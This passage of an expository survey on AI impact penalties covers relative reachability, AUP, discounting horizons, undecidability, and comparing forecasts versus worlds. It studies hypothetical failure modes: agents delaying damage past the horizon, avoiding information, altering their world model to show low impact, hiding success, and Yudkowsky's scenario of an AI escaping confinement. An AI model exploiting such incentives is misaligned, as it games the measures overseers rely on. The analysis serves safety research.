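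Weights solve this. Krakovna and colleagues suggested them for another purpose, because people care more about being able to reach some states than others. Each state s gets a weight w_s, and the penalty becomes

d(actual; baseline) = Σ w_s · max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

If the weights add up to 1, this sum lies between 0 and 1, because no single loss exceeds 1. The weights can't all be equal, since infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity, so someone has to decide which states matter more. The weights could be 1/2 for the first state on a list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. An agent that looked only at the first ten states would then get the penalty wrong by less than 0.001. However, the eleventh state would barely affect the penalty, whatever that state was. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback.

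AUP has a finite set of goals, so it avoids the infinite average, but it needs a discount factor below 1. For example, one goal pays 1 point for every step on which the block exists. If the block survives whether or not the agent presses the button, the penalty should be 0, but without discounting both Q-values are infinite and their difference is undefined. Krakovna and colleagues left the undiscounted version of this measure out of their experiments because of convergence problems.

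### One method for every case, or an answer in one case

Undecidability rules out a single program that finds the penalty in every case. For any one button, the penalty is either 0 or 1, so either the program that prints 0 or the program that prints 1 is correct. An agent that doesn't know which one is correct needs a method that covers the cases it will meet, and in many worlds such a method exists.

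Under Rule 90, for example, the outermost 1s of a finite pattern move one cell outwards at every step. A pattern that spans 3 cells spans 5 after one step and 21 after nine. An agent can find out whether it ever turns into a given pattern 21 cells wide by running the rule for nine steps and comparing the two, because no other step can produce a match. The same question can be harder to answer for other automata. *Computational Processes and Incompleteness* (2009) reports that reachability problems in one-dimensional cellular automata have every level of difficulty possible for such a search problem, from decidable to as hard as the halting problem.

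Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to whole AI systems. Like Gumbau Mezquita, they use Rice's theorem to show that no method can check every system. But they also show how to build infinitely many systems that provably pass a given test, by combining components with proven behaviour and making each system stop after a fixed number of steps. A designer who chooses an agent's environment and available actions has a similar freedom to build a system that can be checked.

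Limiting the size of the world also removes the undecidability. Salo and Törmä note that reachability between patterns with finitely many live cells is as hard as the halting problem on Life's infinite grid. Reachability is only PSPACE-complete for patterns that repeat in every direction, which behave like patterns on a finite board whose edges wrap round. A search on such a board eventually runs out of new configurations, though checking all 2^100 configurations of a ten-by-ten board at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about real computers. A megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and they would prefer designs that stop within about 2^80 steps.

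Undiscounted reachability is the best probability of ever reaching a target. When a world has few enough states to list and the agent can see which one it is in, computing this probability takes only polynomial time, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute it for every finite, partly observed world, even to within 1/3. An agent in a partly observed world has to plan with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states, and even a few states allow infinitely many beliefs.

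Fijalkow and colleagues prove that approximation to any precision becomes possible again in worlds where an agent can always keep track of the state once it knows it. For example, an agent that has seen the vase behind the door can keep track of it if nothing can happen to the vase without the agent noticing.

### What a search can confirm

On an infinite grid, the search never runs out of configurations. An agent can try every single action, then every sequence of two, then of three, and it will eventually find a route from x to y if one exists. As with waiting for a pattern to appear in Life, the search can confirm that y is reachable but not that it is unreachable. Kari calls this kind of question semi-decidable. In a world with chance events, the best probability of reaching y within n steps rises towards R(x; y) as n grows. The agent therefore always has a lower bound on reachability,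 but its only upper bound is the trivial one of 1.

A penalty subtracts one reachability from another. Suppose a long search has found a way for the agent to reach some state with probability 0.9 from the baseline and 0.2 from the actual state, so the estimated loss is 0.7. Further searching might raise the 0.9 to 1, making the loss 0.8, or raise the 0.2 to 0.9, making it 0. The agent doesn't know at any stage which way the estimate will move next.

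A cleverer search wouldn't help. Suppose the agent can reach some state from the baseline only if program A halts, and from the actual state only if program B halts. The loss is 1 if A halts and B doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Confirming a loss of 1 requires confirming that B runs forever. If B does run forever, confirming a loss of 0 requires confirming that A does too. No method can do either in general. *A note on the differences of computably enumerable reals* (Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye, 2016) proves more broadly that for every number a program can approach from below but not compute, there is another number, also approachable from below, such that no program can approach their difference from above or below.

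Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of answers that converge on the right one. The difference between two reachabilities is limit computable. The agent can stop the program at any time and take the latest answer, but it doesn't know how long it must wait for a good one.

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used reachability estimates that could only rise. Their agent began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and raised an estimate when it observed a move that completed a route. In a deterministic environment, these estimates are never too high, but the penalty can still be too high or too low. For example, an agent that had pushed a box aside but never tried pushing it back would be penalized for a change it could undo.

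### How far ahead is far enough

Discounting puts a ceiling on everything the agent hasn't looked at. The rollout penalty gives weight (1 − γ)γ^k to the moment k steps ahead. Suppose that the deviation at each moment lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent simulates the first H moments, from k = 0 to k = H − 1. It then leaves out at most

(1 − γ)(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + …) = γ^H

If the designer accepts an error of ε, then H must be large enough that γ^H ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives H · ln γ ≤ ln ε. Since γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

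H ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

For an error of 0.01, the agent needs a horizon of 152 steps at γ = 0.97, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Each time 1 − γ shrinks by a factor of ten, the horizon grows by about the same factor. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.001, lengthens the horizon much less, from 459 to 688 steps at γ = 0.99.

The factor 1 − γ in the rollout penalty makes the weights add up to 1. AUP's Q-values lack that factor, so for a goal that gives at most 1 point a step, the part beyond the horizon can be as large as γ^H/(1 − γ). Keeping the error to 0.01 at γ = 0.99 then requires a horizon of 917 steps. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) uses this version of the formula.

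Relative reachability has two discount factors, γ for the steps of the rollout and γᵣ for the length of the route from each of those steps to a target. If both are 0.99 and the designer allows a total error of 0.01, split equally between the rollout and the search, the agent needs a 528-step rollout and a 528-step search from every state along it. If γᵣ is 1, no search depth is guaranteed to be enough on an infinite grid, however short the rollout is.

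No program can choose, for every world, a horizon long enough that everything that will ever happen has happened by then, so a designer cannot count on such a horizon to replace discounting. A program that could choose one for every world would also compute an upper limit on how long any halting Turing machine runs, and the busy beaver function outgrows every limit that a program can compute.

Leike and Hutter prove that, with discounting, an agent in a known, computable environment can compute a policy within ε of the best. An exactly best policy is only limit computable, because two actions may be equally good and no finite calculation is guaranteed to confirm an exact tie. This matters little, since an agent that picks the wrong one of two nearly equal actions loses very little. The requirement that the environment be known matters more. AIXI, a theoretical agent, takes into account every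 environment that a program could generate. Leike and Hutter show that for some versions of AIXI even near-best policies are uncomputable, and a fixed lifetime doesn't change this. A bounded horizon therefore makes the penalty computable only for an agent that already has a model of its world.

### The cost of searching over policies

An inaction rollout takes little computation because the agent does the same thing at every step, so a horizon of 459 steps requires simulating only 459 steps. Reachability and Q-values depend on the best policy, and to find it the agent has to consider every action it could take at each step. With four actions and no chance events, there are 4^459 possible action sequences, or about 10^276.

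Kearns and colleagues designed a planner that needs only a simulator and whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. From the current state it tries each action several times, does the same from each state that results, and stops at the horizon H. The running time still grows exponentially with H, and they prove that in general it must. Their example is a world shaped like a tree, where every step is a choice between two branches and one randomly chosen tip at depth H carries a reward. To find the reward, a planner has to try a sizeable share of the 2^H tips.

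In many worlds, different sequences of actions lead to the same state, and an agent that recognises this can avoid most of the computation. Kearns and colleagues point out that if the agent can reach only N states, the tree needs no more than about N × H entries, where H is the horizon. The room with two vases has 40 states, so a horizon of 459 requires at most about 18,360 entries.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how much lookahead an agent needs in 155 games and puzzles commonly used as test environments. They used a program to list every state of each one, tens of millions in some cases. They then calculated how many steps the agent must search exhaustively to identify the best action if it plays random moves after those steps. For most of the 155, this number was far smaller than the length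 of the game. In about two thirds, the agent could choose whichever action did best when followed only by random moves.

This result is more encouraging for planning in general than for penalties. The games had no chance events and lasted at most 200 steps, and the agent only had to rank its actions. A penalty depends on the size of the values, and random play can rank the actions correctly while badly underestimating what a skilled agent could achieve after each one.

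### Harm after the horizon

At γ = 0.99, permanent damage that begins at step 1,000 has a weight of only about 0.00004. In the earlier example, with β = 10 and d = 0.5, the agent loses 2 points by taking the detour round the vase. It loses 5 points if the vase breaks at once, but only 0.0002 points if the vase breaks at step 1,000. Once the delay reaches 92 steps, the agent loses fewer points by letting the vase break than by taking the detour.

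An agent that can influence the timing therefore gains by postponing the damage, which can be easy. Salo and Törmä use a Life pattern that fires a glider every 48 steps, together with a device that emits one glider for every four it receives. Suppose this pattern fires into a chain of these devices and the last one points at a block. The first glider comes out of the chain after about 192 steps with one device, 768 with two, and 3,072 with three. At γ = 0.99, three devices reduce the weight of the lost block to about 4 × 10^−14.

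Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent never receives the rest of the penalty, because the collision is already part of the baseline when it happens. With a baseline of inaction since the start of the episode, the agent is penalized for the loss when it happens, if the episode is still running. But an agent that discounts its own future rewards gives a penalty 1,000 steps away the same tiny weight when it decides whether to start the gun. The designer can raise the weight at step 1,000 to 0.37 by setting γ to 0.999, but this makes the horizon ten times longer, and the search over policies grows exponentially with the horizon.

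### Cut-offs, margins and bounded model checking

Another option is to count any damage within H steps in full and ignore everything later. The table compares the weight that permanent damage receives under this cut-off and under discounting.

| Damage begins at step | Cut-off after 459 steps | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 450 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
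| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

With the cut-off, an agent gains nothing by delaying damage from step 10 to step 450, but escapes the penalty entirely by delaying it to step 460. Naiff and Goel discuss a related scheme in which the agent chooses a plan for a whole window of steps and compares it with doing nothing throughout. This gives the agent a reason to close a door it has opened within the window. But it may also undo things it should leave alone, and it still receives no penalty for damage after the window.

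A designer can add a safety margin to the penalty to cover consequences the agent hasn't examined. If the block is intact after H steps, the discounted penalty lies between 0 and γ^H, and a cautious designer can use the upper bound. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) describes planners that keep similar lower and upper bounds and, with discounting, can bring them arbitrarily close together. Fijalkow and colleagues note that existing tools also compute both bounds for undiscounted reachability under partial observation, but with no general guarantee that the bounds will converge to the same value.

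Adding the same margin to every action changes no decision, so a margin helps only if the agent can drop it for actions whose effects are clearly over. The agent can drop it after walking round the vase, because nothing in the room is moving, but not after pressing the button, because the machine is still running. Without discounting, the margin for a running machine is the full penalty of 1. The agent incurs this penalty until it can show that the block is safe, which protects the block but also discourages the agent from running many harmless programs.

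Krakovna and colleagues mention methods that require a safe region of states to stay reachable. If nothing can go wrong inside that region, a search of limited depth can cover an unlimited future. But people have to describe the region separately for each task, and impact penalties were supposed to spare them that work.

Software engineers face the same choice when they check programs for errors. In bounded model checking, a tool examines every run of a system up to k steps. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes the usual procedure, which is to start at k = 0 and raise k until a run with the error appears. Such a run proves that the error exists, but finding none is usually inconclusive, so *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models* recommends the method mainly for "bug hunting". For the systems that paper studies, finding out whether they can get stuck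 is PSPACE-complete. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem NP-complete, so a proposed answer is at least quick to check. A rollout also leaves later steps unchecked, so a block that survives H steps may still disappear afterwards.

A bounded check can sometimes prove that a system never goes wrong. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes a completeness threshold, a number k such that if the system can go wrong at all, it can do so within k steps. A check that goes beyond k steps and finds no failure therefore proves that the system cannot fail. According to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, the obvious upper limit on this threshold is exponential in the number of bits that describe a state, which for a ten-by-ten board is again 2^100. The length of the longest run that never repeats a state gives a tighter limit.

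Some thresholds are tiny. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) analyses a program with two size settings and finds that checking one of them at the value 2 is as good as checking it at every value. The other setting still needs a limit, so the guarantee for the whole program holds only up to that limit.

Many household effects also have small thresholds. A vase dropped from a window 100 metres up lands in about five seconds, so a ten-second rollout will include the breakage. An agent has good reason to trust the result if it works out its horizon from the height of the window, but not if the horizon follows from a discount factor the designer chose for the task. To set its horizon the same way for the machine behind the button, the agent would need to know how long the program can run before it halts.

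## The case for counting only predictable effects

A bounded horizon does little to help an agent in a chaotic world, where almost any action changes the next few hundred steps. Some researchers reply that the penalty should cover only the effects an agent can foresee when it acts, which would exclude most of these changes.

### A lifted finger and a close election

Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement disturbs the air, which eventually changes the weather, and the weather delays the conception of a child by a few seconds. A person with different genes is born, and history changes. Yet nobody considers this when deciding whether to lift a finger. Naiff and Goel point out that when people talk about avoiding side effects, they usually mean effects that someone could have predicted at least roughly.

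Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of a close election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't call it high impact, because any number of minor events could have swung an election that close. They ask instead what someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was switched on.

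Daniel Filan, the AI researcher who hosts AXRP, is less sure. He argues that an agent allowed to tip many closely balanced outcomes could have a lot of influence over how the world turns out. But the agent's choices push elections in a particular direction only if it can tell which breakfast favours which candidate. In that case the effect is predictable, so a penalty on predictable effects covers it.

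### Comparing forecasts instead of worlds

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to move a box, and the weather is so chaotic that rain on day 60 has probability 1/2 either way. Suppose also that the weather if the agent moves the box is independent of the weather if it doesn't. The four combinations of rain or no rain in the two cases are then equally likely.

| | Rain if the box stays | Dry if the box stays |
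|---|---|---|
| Rain if the box moves | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Dry if the box moves | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In two of the four, the box makes a difference to the weather. If a difference scores 1 and a match scores 0, the expected distance between the two worlds is 0.5. But the forecast is the same for both actions:

|P(rain | move) − P(rain | stay)| = |0.5 − 0.5| = 0

The first calculation compares the worlds and then averages over what might happen. The second makes the forecasts and then compares them, so it gives 0 for any effect the agent can't foresee.

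The first method gets worse as features are added. If there are ten unpredictable yes-or-no features like the rain, and the deviation is 1 when any feature differs, then walking carefully past the vase has an expected distance of 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 0.999, while breaking the vase has a distance of 1. With β = 10, sparing the vase lowers the agent's penalty by only about 0.01 points, and the agent loses 2 points by taking the detour. The designer would have to raise β above 2,048 to make the detour worthwhile. At that weight every action carries a penalty of more than 2,000 points, so an agent with a 50-point task does nothing. Naiff and Goel argue for predictable impact, but their illustrative formula averages the largest difference between features, so it gives 0.5 for the rain.

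Armstrong and Levinstein compare forecasts. Their simplest measure is

R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" defines X as the event that the AI gets switched on and ¬X as the event that it stays off. To give ¬X a definite meaning, the paper proposes a setup in which the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. V is a list of values for features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list should cover millions or billions of features, but nobody has to measure them because the AI only needs to forecast them. SafeLife, a test environment based on the Game of Life, later also compared distributions.

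The features are a coarse-graining, meaning that they describe the world with summary quantities instead of full detail. The method needs a coarse-graining because a world with a running AI is never identical, atom for atom, to a world without it, so every exact state has probability zero in at least one of the two forecasts.

Rule 90 shows what coarse features change. Imagine a stretch of 5,000 cells, with 0s everywhere else, and an agent that is 99% sure of the state of each cell. It flips the middle one. The flip has again changed 1,024 cells after 1,023 steps, but each of these is the exclusive-or of 1,024 starting cells, and a single wrong guess among them reverses the answer. The flip therefore shifts the agent's forecast for any one of these cells by only 0.98^1,024, or about one in a billion. (The 0.98 is 0.99 − 0.01, the margin by which each guess is more likely right than wrong.)

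One step later, the flip affects two cells, each of which depends on only two starting cells, and shifts both forecasts by 0.98², or 0.96. So an effect can drop out of the forecasts for individual cells at one step and return at the next, but it never disappears from the forecast for the whole row. A finite pattern under Rule 90 determines the pattern it came from, so the flip always changes the probability of some statement about the whole row by 0.98.

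Unpredictable features can also make Armstrong and Levinstein's formula give a near-zero value for a real effect. With 100 independent features that are each "yes" half the time, every possible list of values has probability 2^−100. If the AI forces one feature to be always "yes", half of the lists become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. No list's probability changes by more than 2^−100, so R is about 10^−30. Half the sum of the absolute changes over all the lists is 0.5, the same as for that feature alone. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their maximum could also work, and a designer would need one here.

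### The dispute over butterfly effects

Armstrong proposed coarse features in 2012, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, objected at once. He expected a powerful AI with such a penalty to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. In his example, the AI answers "yes" to a question, which makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

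One reply was that the AI would not foresee any of this. If a hurricane depends on a million events as an exclusive-or depends on its inputs, the AI would need nearly perfect knowledge of nearly all of them for one sneeze to change its forecast. The arithmetic is the same as for the flipped cell. Yudkowsky answered that a single foreseeable chain of events is enough. The AI's answer might predictably lead a researcher to leave his partner, and the AI would then do everything it could to reunite them.

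His objection works against a penalty that averages distances between worlds and uses inaction since the start as its baseline. Such a penalty counts the lasting butterfly effects of every action, and an agent able to control the weather could lower its penalty by doing so. Comparing forecasts limits this incentive to the effects the agent foresees. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive, because once the hurricane has failed to form, the next baseline includes an intact Florida. However, if a stepwise penalty averages distances over a long rollout, every action still incurs a large penalty. The starting state is the worst baseline here, since it gives the agent a reason to keep the weather from changing even if the agent never caused a butterfly effect.

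An agent can also avoid the penalty by doing nothing, so it never gains by seizing control if its task is worth at most 1 point and the penalty for doing so is always at least 1. Armstrong therefore wanted to penalize the largest deviation in any feature at any moment, so that an agent could not erase the penalty for a takeover by tidying up afterwards. This requires at least one feature that changes detectably when the agent takes over.

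Filan and Krakovna later discussed the same problem. Filan worried that running any computer warms the air, which changes the weather, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. He found it hard to see how a penalty could work without a description of the world close to the one people use. Krakovna replied that people's descriptions also distinguish a world with one child from a world with another, but people cannot predict that a different route to work will lead to a different child. She suggested either separating butterfly effects from other effects and adding them to the baseline, or measuring impact with a weak world model that misses them. But she warned that an AI might then cause butterfly effects on purpose.

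Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, describes a related danger. If any action will move every atom in the atmosphere, an agent might as well move them where it wants them. This reasoning holds when the penalty averages distances between worlds, because the penalty is no larger for a useful storm than for an accidental one. A penalty that compares forecasts does increase with steering, because an agent that plans to raise the chance of rain on day 60 from 0.5 to 0.9 must foresee that its plan will work, which produces a deviation of 0.4.

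The agent can't avoid the penalty by working in small steps either. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days for any intelligence, so controlling the weather means adjusting it daily. Each adjustment may shift the forecast only slightly, but on average the shifts must add up to the 0.4 the agent achieves. A stepwise penalty whose rollouts reach day 60 therefore totals at least 0.4. This argument assumes the agent plans and computes its penalty with the same model. If the penalty uses a weaker model, as in Krakovna's second suggestion, the agent can steer the weather in ways the penalty doesn't measure.

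### When ignorance pays

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein remark that an AI's limitations make their approach easier. If the AI has difficulty predicting a feature, its forecasts with and without its own action are likely to be close together, which helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But it also means that when two agents do the same damage, the worse forecaster receives a smaller penalty. Suppose two agents each push open a door and break a vase behind it, with β = 10 and a deviation of 1 for breaking the vase. The agent that was 90% sure the vase was there loses 9 points, while the one that gave it a 5% chance loses half a point.

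An agent may still have good reason to find out more. If it thinks there is a 15% chance that the vase is there, it expects to lose 1.5 points on average by pushing the door, so it pushes rather than lose 2 points by taking a detour. If it can look first without losing points, it takes the detour only when it sees the vase, and its average loss falls to 0.3 points.

In the rain example, the incentive is reversed. Suppose moving the box earns 3 points, and someone offers the agent a perfect forecast of what will happen if it moves the box and if it doesn't. If the agent declines the forecast, it moves the box and gets 3 points with no penalty. If it accepts, then half the time it learns that moving the box would change the weather. The penalty for that would be 10 points, so it leaves the box alone, and its average earnings fall to 1.5 points. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1.5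 points to avoid seeing the forecast. This differs from the vase example because moving the box might bring rain or prevent it, and these possibilities cancel only while the agent doesn't know which will happen. Pushing the door can only harm the vase, so there is no opposite effect to cancel the harm.

Naiff and Goel worry about a more drastic step, in which the agent changes its own world model until it predicts little impact. They think the agent has even more incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model also frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. A designer could compute the penalty with a separate model that the agent can't alter. But the agent may learn to predict effects that the separate model can't, and it could then steer outcomes unnoticed again.

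Armstrong and Levinstein also consider using a better predictor than the AI itself. The AI would estimate the distance between the two forecasts that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would make. This removes the advantage of being a poor forecaster, but the rain counts as an effect again. The estimated distance is still 0.5, because such a reasoner might foresee rain in one world and not in the other, even though the AI can't tell which. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an ideal reasoner with complete data might always detect the AI's presence. They propose asking how much randomly sampled data about the future it would need before one hypothesis, AI on or AI off, became more than ten times as likely as the other. A small sample would be enough to detect an AI that had reorganized the world.

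### Someone has to choose the features

An agent may foresee that an action is equally likely to help or harm a million people by the same amount. If doing nothing affects nobody, the average benefit is zero whether or not the agent acts, so a penalty based on the change in average benefit is also zero. But the two distributions of outcomes do not overlap, since the action is certain to affect a million people and doing nothing is certain to affect nobody.

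One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures compares averages. It takes a large set of utility functions, which assign numerical scores to outcomes, and calculates how much the AI's presence changes the expected value of each. It detects the gamble only if the set includes a function such as "1 if anyone is harmed", whose average rises from 0 to 0.5. AUP's Q-values are also averages, so its auxiliary goals must be chosen with the same care.

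Predictable effects can also be unimportant. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different within a billion years. If the penalty measures how much mass has moved, killing every human being adds almost nothing to it. Filan describes an AI that has to cool a data centre. Ordinary cooling disturbs the atmosphere and sends hurricanes to empty land. The AI could cool the centre more effectively by sending the same number of hurricanes to industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas. Both plans receive the same penalty if it depends only on the number of hurricanes, but not if it depends on where they land and the AI can foresee that.

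Filan suspects that choosing good features requires as much human input as teaching an AI what people value, in which case designers could teach it those values and drop the penalty. Naiff and Goel think the features are easier to specify than values. Two people with opposite values can agree that an invasion is momentous, even if only one of them opposes it. Rough proxies also work, because the disappearance of the moon would signal enormous changes even to someone with no interest in the moon. Naiff and Goel suggest that an AI first learn its world model and that people then train a separate classifier to recognize high-impact actions. Turner rejects measuring changes in the world's state and would measure the agent's abilities instead.

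Success at the task can be a predictable effect too. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if an AI achieves anything noticeable, people will report and comment on it, which may alter economic policy or the development of AI. There may then be no safe weight for the penalty, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. The AI might also try to hide its success, as in Arbital's example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics unchanged.

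Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to compare only worlds in which the task has succeeded. For example, an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and if that stock outperforms all the others, people announce the result. Without the AI, a random pick would do equally well one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the world where the AI's pick won with the world where a random pick won, so the AI isn't penalized for the win itself but would still be penalized for taking over the stock exchange.

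### Whether coarse features are predictable

Even when people agree on the features, the agent still has to forecast them. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tested whether computationally irreducible processes are unpredictable at every level of description. They used the 256 elementary cellular automata, which include Rules 90 and 110. Each is a rule for updating a row of two-state cells, where a cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours.

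They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, using a fixed table that discards information. They then looked for a rule that governs the coarse cells exactly. For any starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give the same result as coarse-graining first and running the new rule for one step. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16, which include Rule 30, for a deep reason or because their computers were too slow.

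Rule 146 is one of the successes. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and set a coarse cell to 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so a run of 1s loses one coarse cell at each end with every coarse step. A run of 30 coarse cells (90 original cells) disappears after 15 coarse steps (45 original steps). An agent can work this out without simulating anything.

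*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) describes changing one three-cell segment at the start of a Rule 146 run. The difference spread through the pattern without limit, but the coarse row did not change, because both versions of the segment counted as 0. An agent penalized for changing coarse cells could make this change and know that its penalty was exactly zero, even though the change had a butterfly effect on the cells underneath.

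Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld regard Rule 110 as the only elementary rule proven irreducible, and its simplest coarse description carries almost no information. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If each 01010 block counts as 1 and every other block as 0, the coarse row is all 0s after one step and stays that way. This is perfectly predictable, but no later action can affect it, so a penalty based on it would never deter anything.

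The 2006 paper has a more useful example, a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the unspecified entries in its rule table so that those cells stay the same, and found a coarse description in which every cell keeps its state forever. The description records three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. They also argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale, but their evidence is numerical, and some of it concerns trivial descriptions like the one for Rule 110.

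These searches accepted any description that turned out to be predictable, but the designer of a penalty has to start with what people care about, which may not be predictable. In the button world, "the block is present" is a very coarse feature, yet forecasting it still requires solving the halting problem.

### What noise changes

The button world has exact rules, but physical systems are noisy, and noise can make some long-term questions easier. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, by Asarin and Bouajjani, studies reachability in systems subject to small disturbances. The paper counts a target as reachable under perturbation if the system can reach it however small the limit on disturbances, as long as the limit is above zero. A search can confirm that a target is reachable in the exact system, and the paper proves that a program can confirm that a target is unreachable in the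 perturbed one. In a robust system, tiny disturbances don't change which targets are reachable, so the two questions have the same answer. An agent can run both programs at once, and one will eventually stop, so reachability is decidable in robust systems. In systems that aren't robust, the perturbed question can be undecidable too.

A forecaster who doesn't know whether it will rain on Wednesday may still be able to give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for a date next year. In a system that can simulate a Turing machine, however, even such long-run statistics can be uncomputable. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) show in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* that random noise removes this obstacle for computable systems confined to a bounded region of ordinary space. If each step lands at a random point within a distance ε of where it would land without noise,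 then for almost every ε a program can compute the system's long-run distributions.

The theorem helps less with an impact penalty than it seems to. With the bell-shaped noise that Braverman and colleagues also consider, the system has the same long-run distribution whatever state it starts from. An agent that compared long-run forecasts would therefore get a penalty of zero even if it broke the vase. The agent has to compare forecasts for a time when the broken vase still makes a difference, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

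The theorem also depends on the system being bounded. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise destroys uncomputability in every finite-dimensional system, but note that an ordinary computer with unlimited storage could compute reliably despite noise. The computer scientist Peter Gács constructed cellular automata that do this on an infinite row of cells, even though every cell has a small chance of error at every step. Groups of cells act as single cells of a larger automaton, which corrects errors within the groups, and still larger groups correct the errors that remain. Such an automaton can run any program and give the right output with high probability. It is therefore still undecidable, as it would be without noise, whether the automaton is likely ever to report that its program has halted.

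## The case for measuring what the agent can still do

A penalty on predictable effects requires people to choose the features, and some features are unpredictable however coarse they are. Alexander Turner, who devised AUP, thinks the underlying problem is comparing states of the world at all. In his view, a change in the world has an impact on someone if and only if it affects how well they can achieve their goals.

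### Traffic jams and lost keys

In *Deducing Impact* (2019), Turner gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are late and little to anyone else. Both groups live in the same world, so the state of the world can't explain the difference. A week later, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he gave himself three minutes to list events that a measure based on changes in objects would get wrong, including losing one's keys, failing an important exam and losing one's sight. A commenter added an opposite case, in which the state of the world changes greatly but the person is unaffected. If someone's money is on the moon and they can't spend it, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to them.

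Turner had already expressed this idea as a formula in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which he first proposed AUP. He takes "bad impact" to mean a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, so impact in general is a change in that ability in either direction. Making one paperclip leaves almost every other project possible, while turning the planet into paperclips does not.

The post also proves that if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, it changes how well the agent could pursue at least one other. An agent therefore can't improve its prospects without changing its ability to pursue some other goal, which the penalty could detect. But the theorem covers every goal a program could compute, an infinite set. A practical AUP agent has a few dozen goals, and the affected goal may not be among them.

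Another commenter objected that agents don't compare full states. A useful agent's model of the world leaves out the air molecules it displaces, so comparing states within that model would already pick out what matters. This is the argument for coarse features again, but the model may also leave out things that matter to people and are irrelevant to the agent's task.

### A minute with the fan on

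Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to run a fan for a minute. The moving air will change the weather on day 60, but nobody can predict how. The designer has listed four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point if it is met on day 60. The table gives the highest score the robot can expect on each goal after each action.

| Goal | Do nothing | Run the fan | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
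| There are flowers in the vase | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The battery is full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is raining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before scaling, the AUP penalty is 0 for running the fan and 2 for breaking the vase. The weather may differ in every detail between the first two columns, but that doesn't affect the robot's ability to put flowers in a vase.

A penalty that compares forecasts also gives 0 for the fan, but only because the robot can't foresee the weather. Here, a perfect forecast would change only the last row, so the robot has less reason to avoid learning more.

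This advantage depends on how the designer writes the goals. If each goal were an exact state of the world, including the weather, the robot could hardly ever reach one on purpose, and running the fan would change which states remained possible. Relative reachability has this problem in a chaotic world unless the designer leaves the weather out of the state description.

The robot can also learn the numbers in such a table without simulating anything. AUP uses Q-learning, a standard method that corrects an estimate after each step the agent takes:

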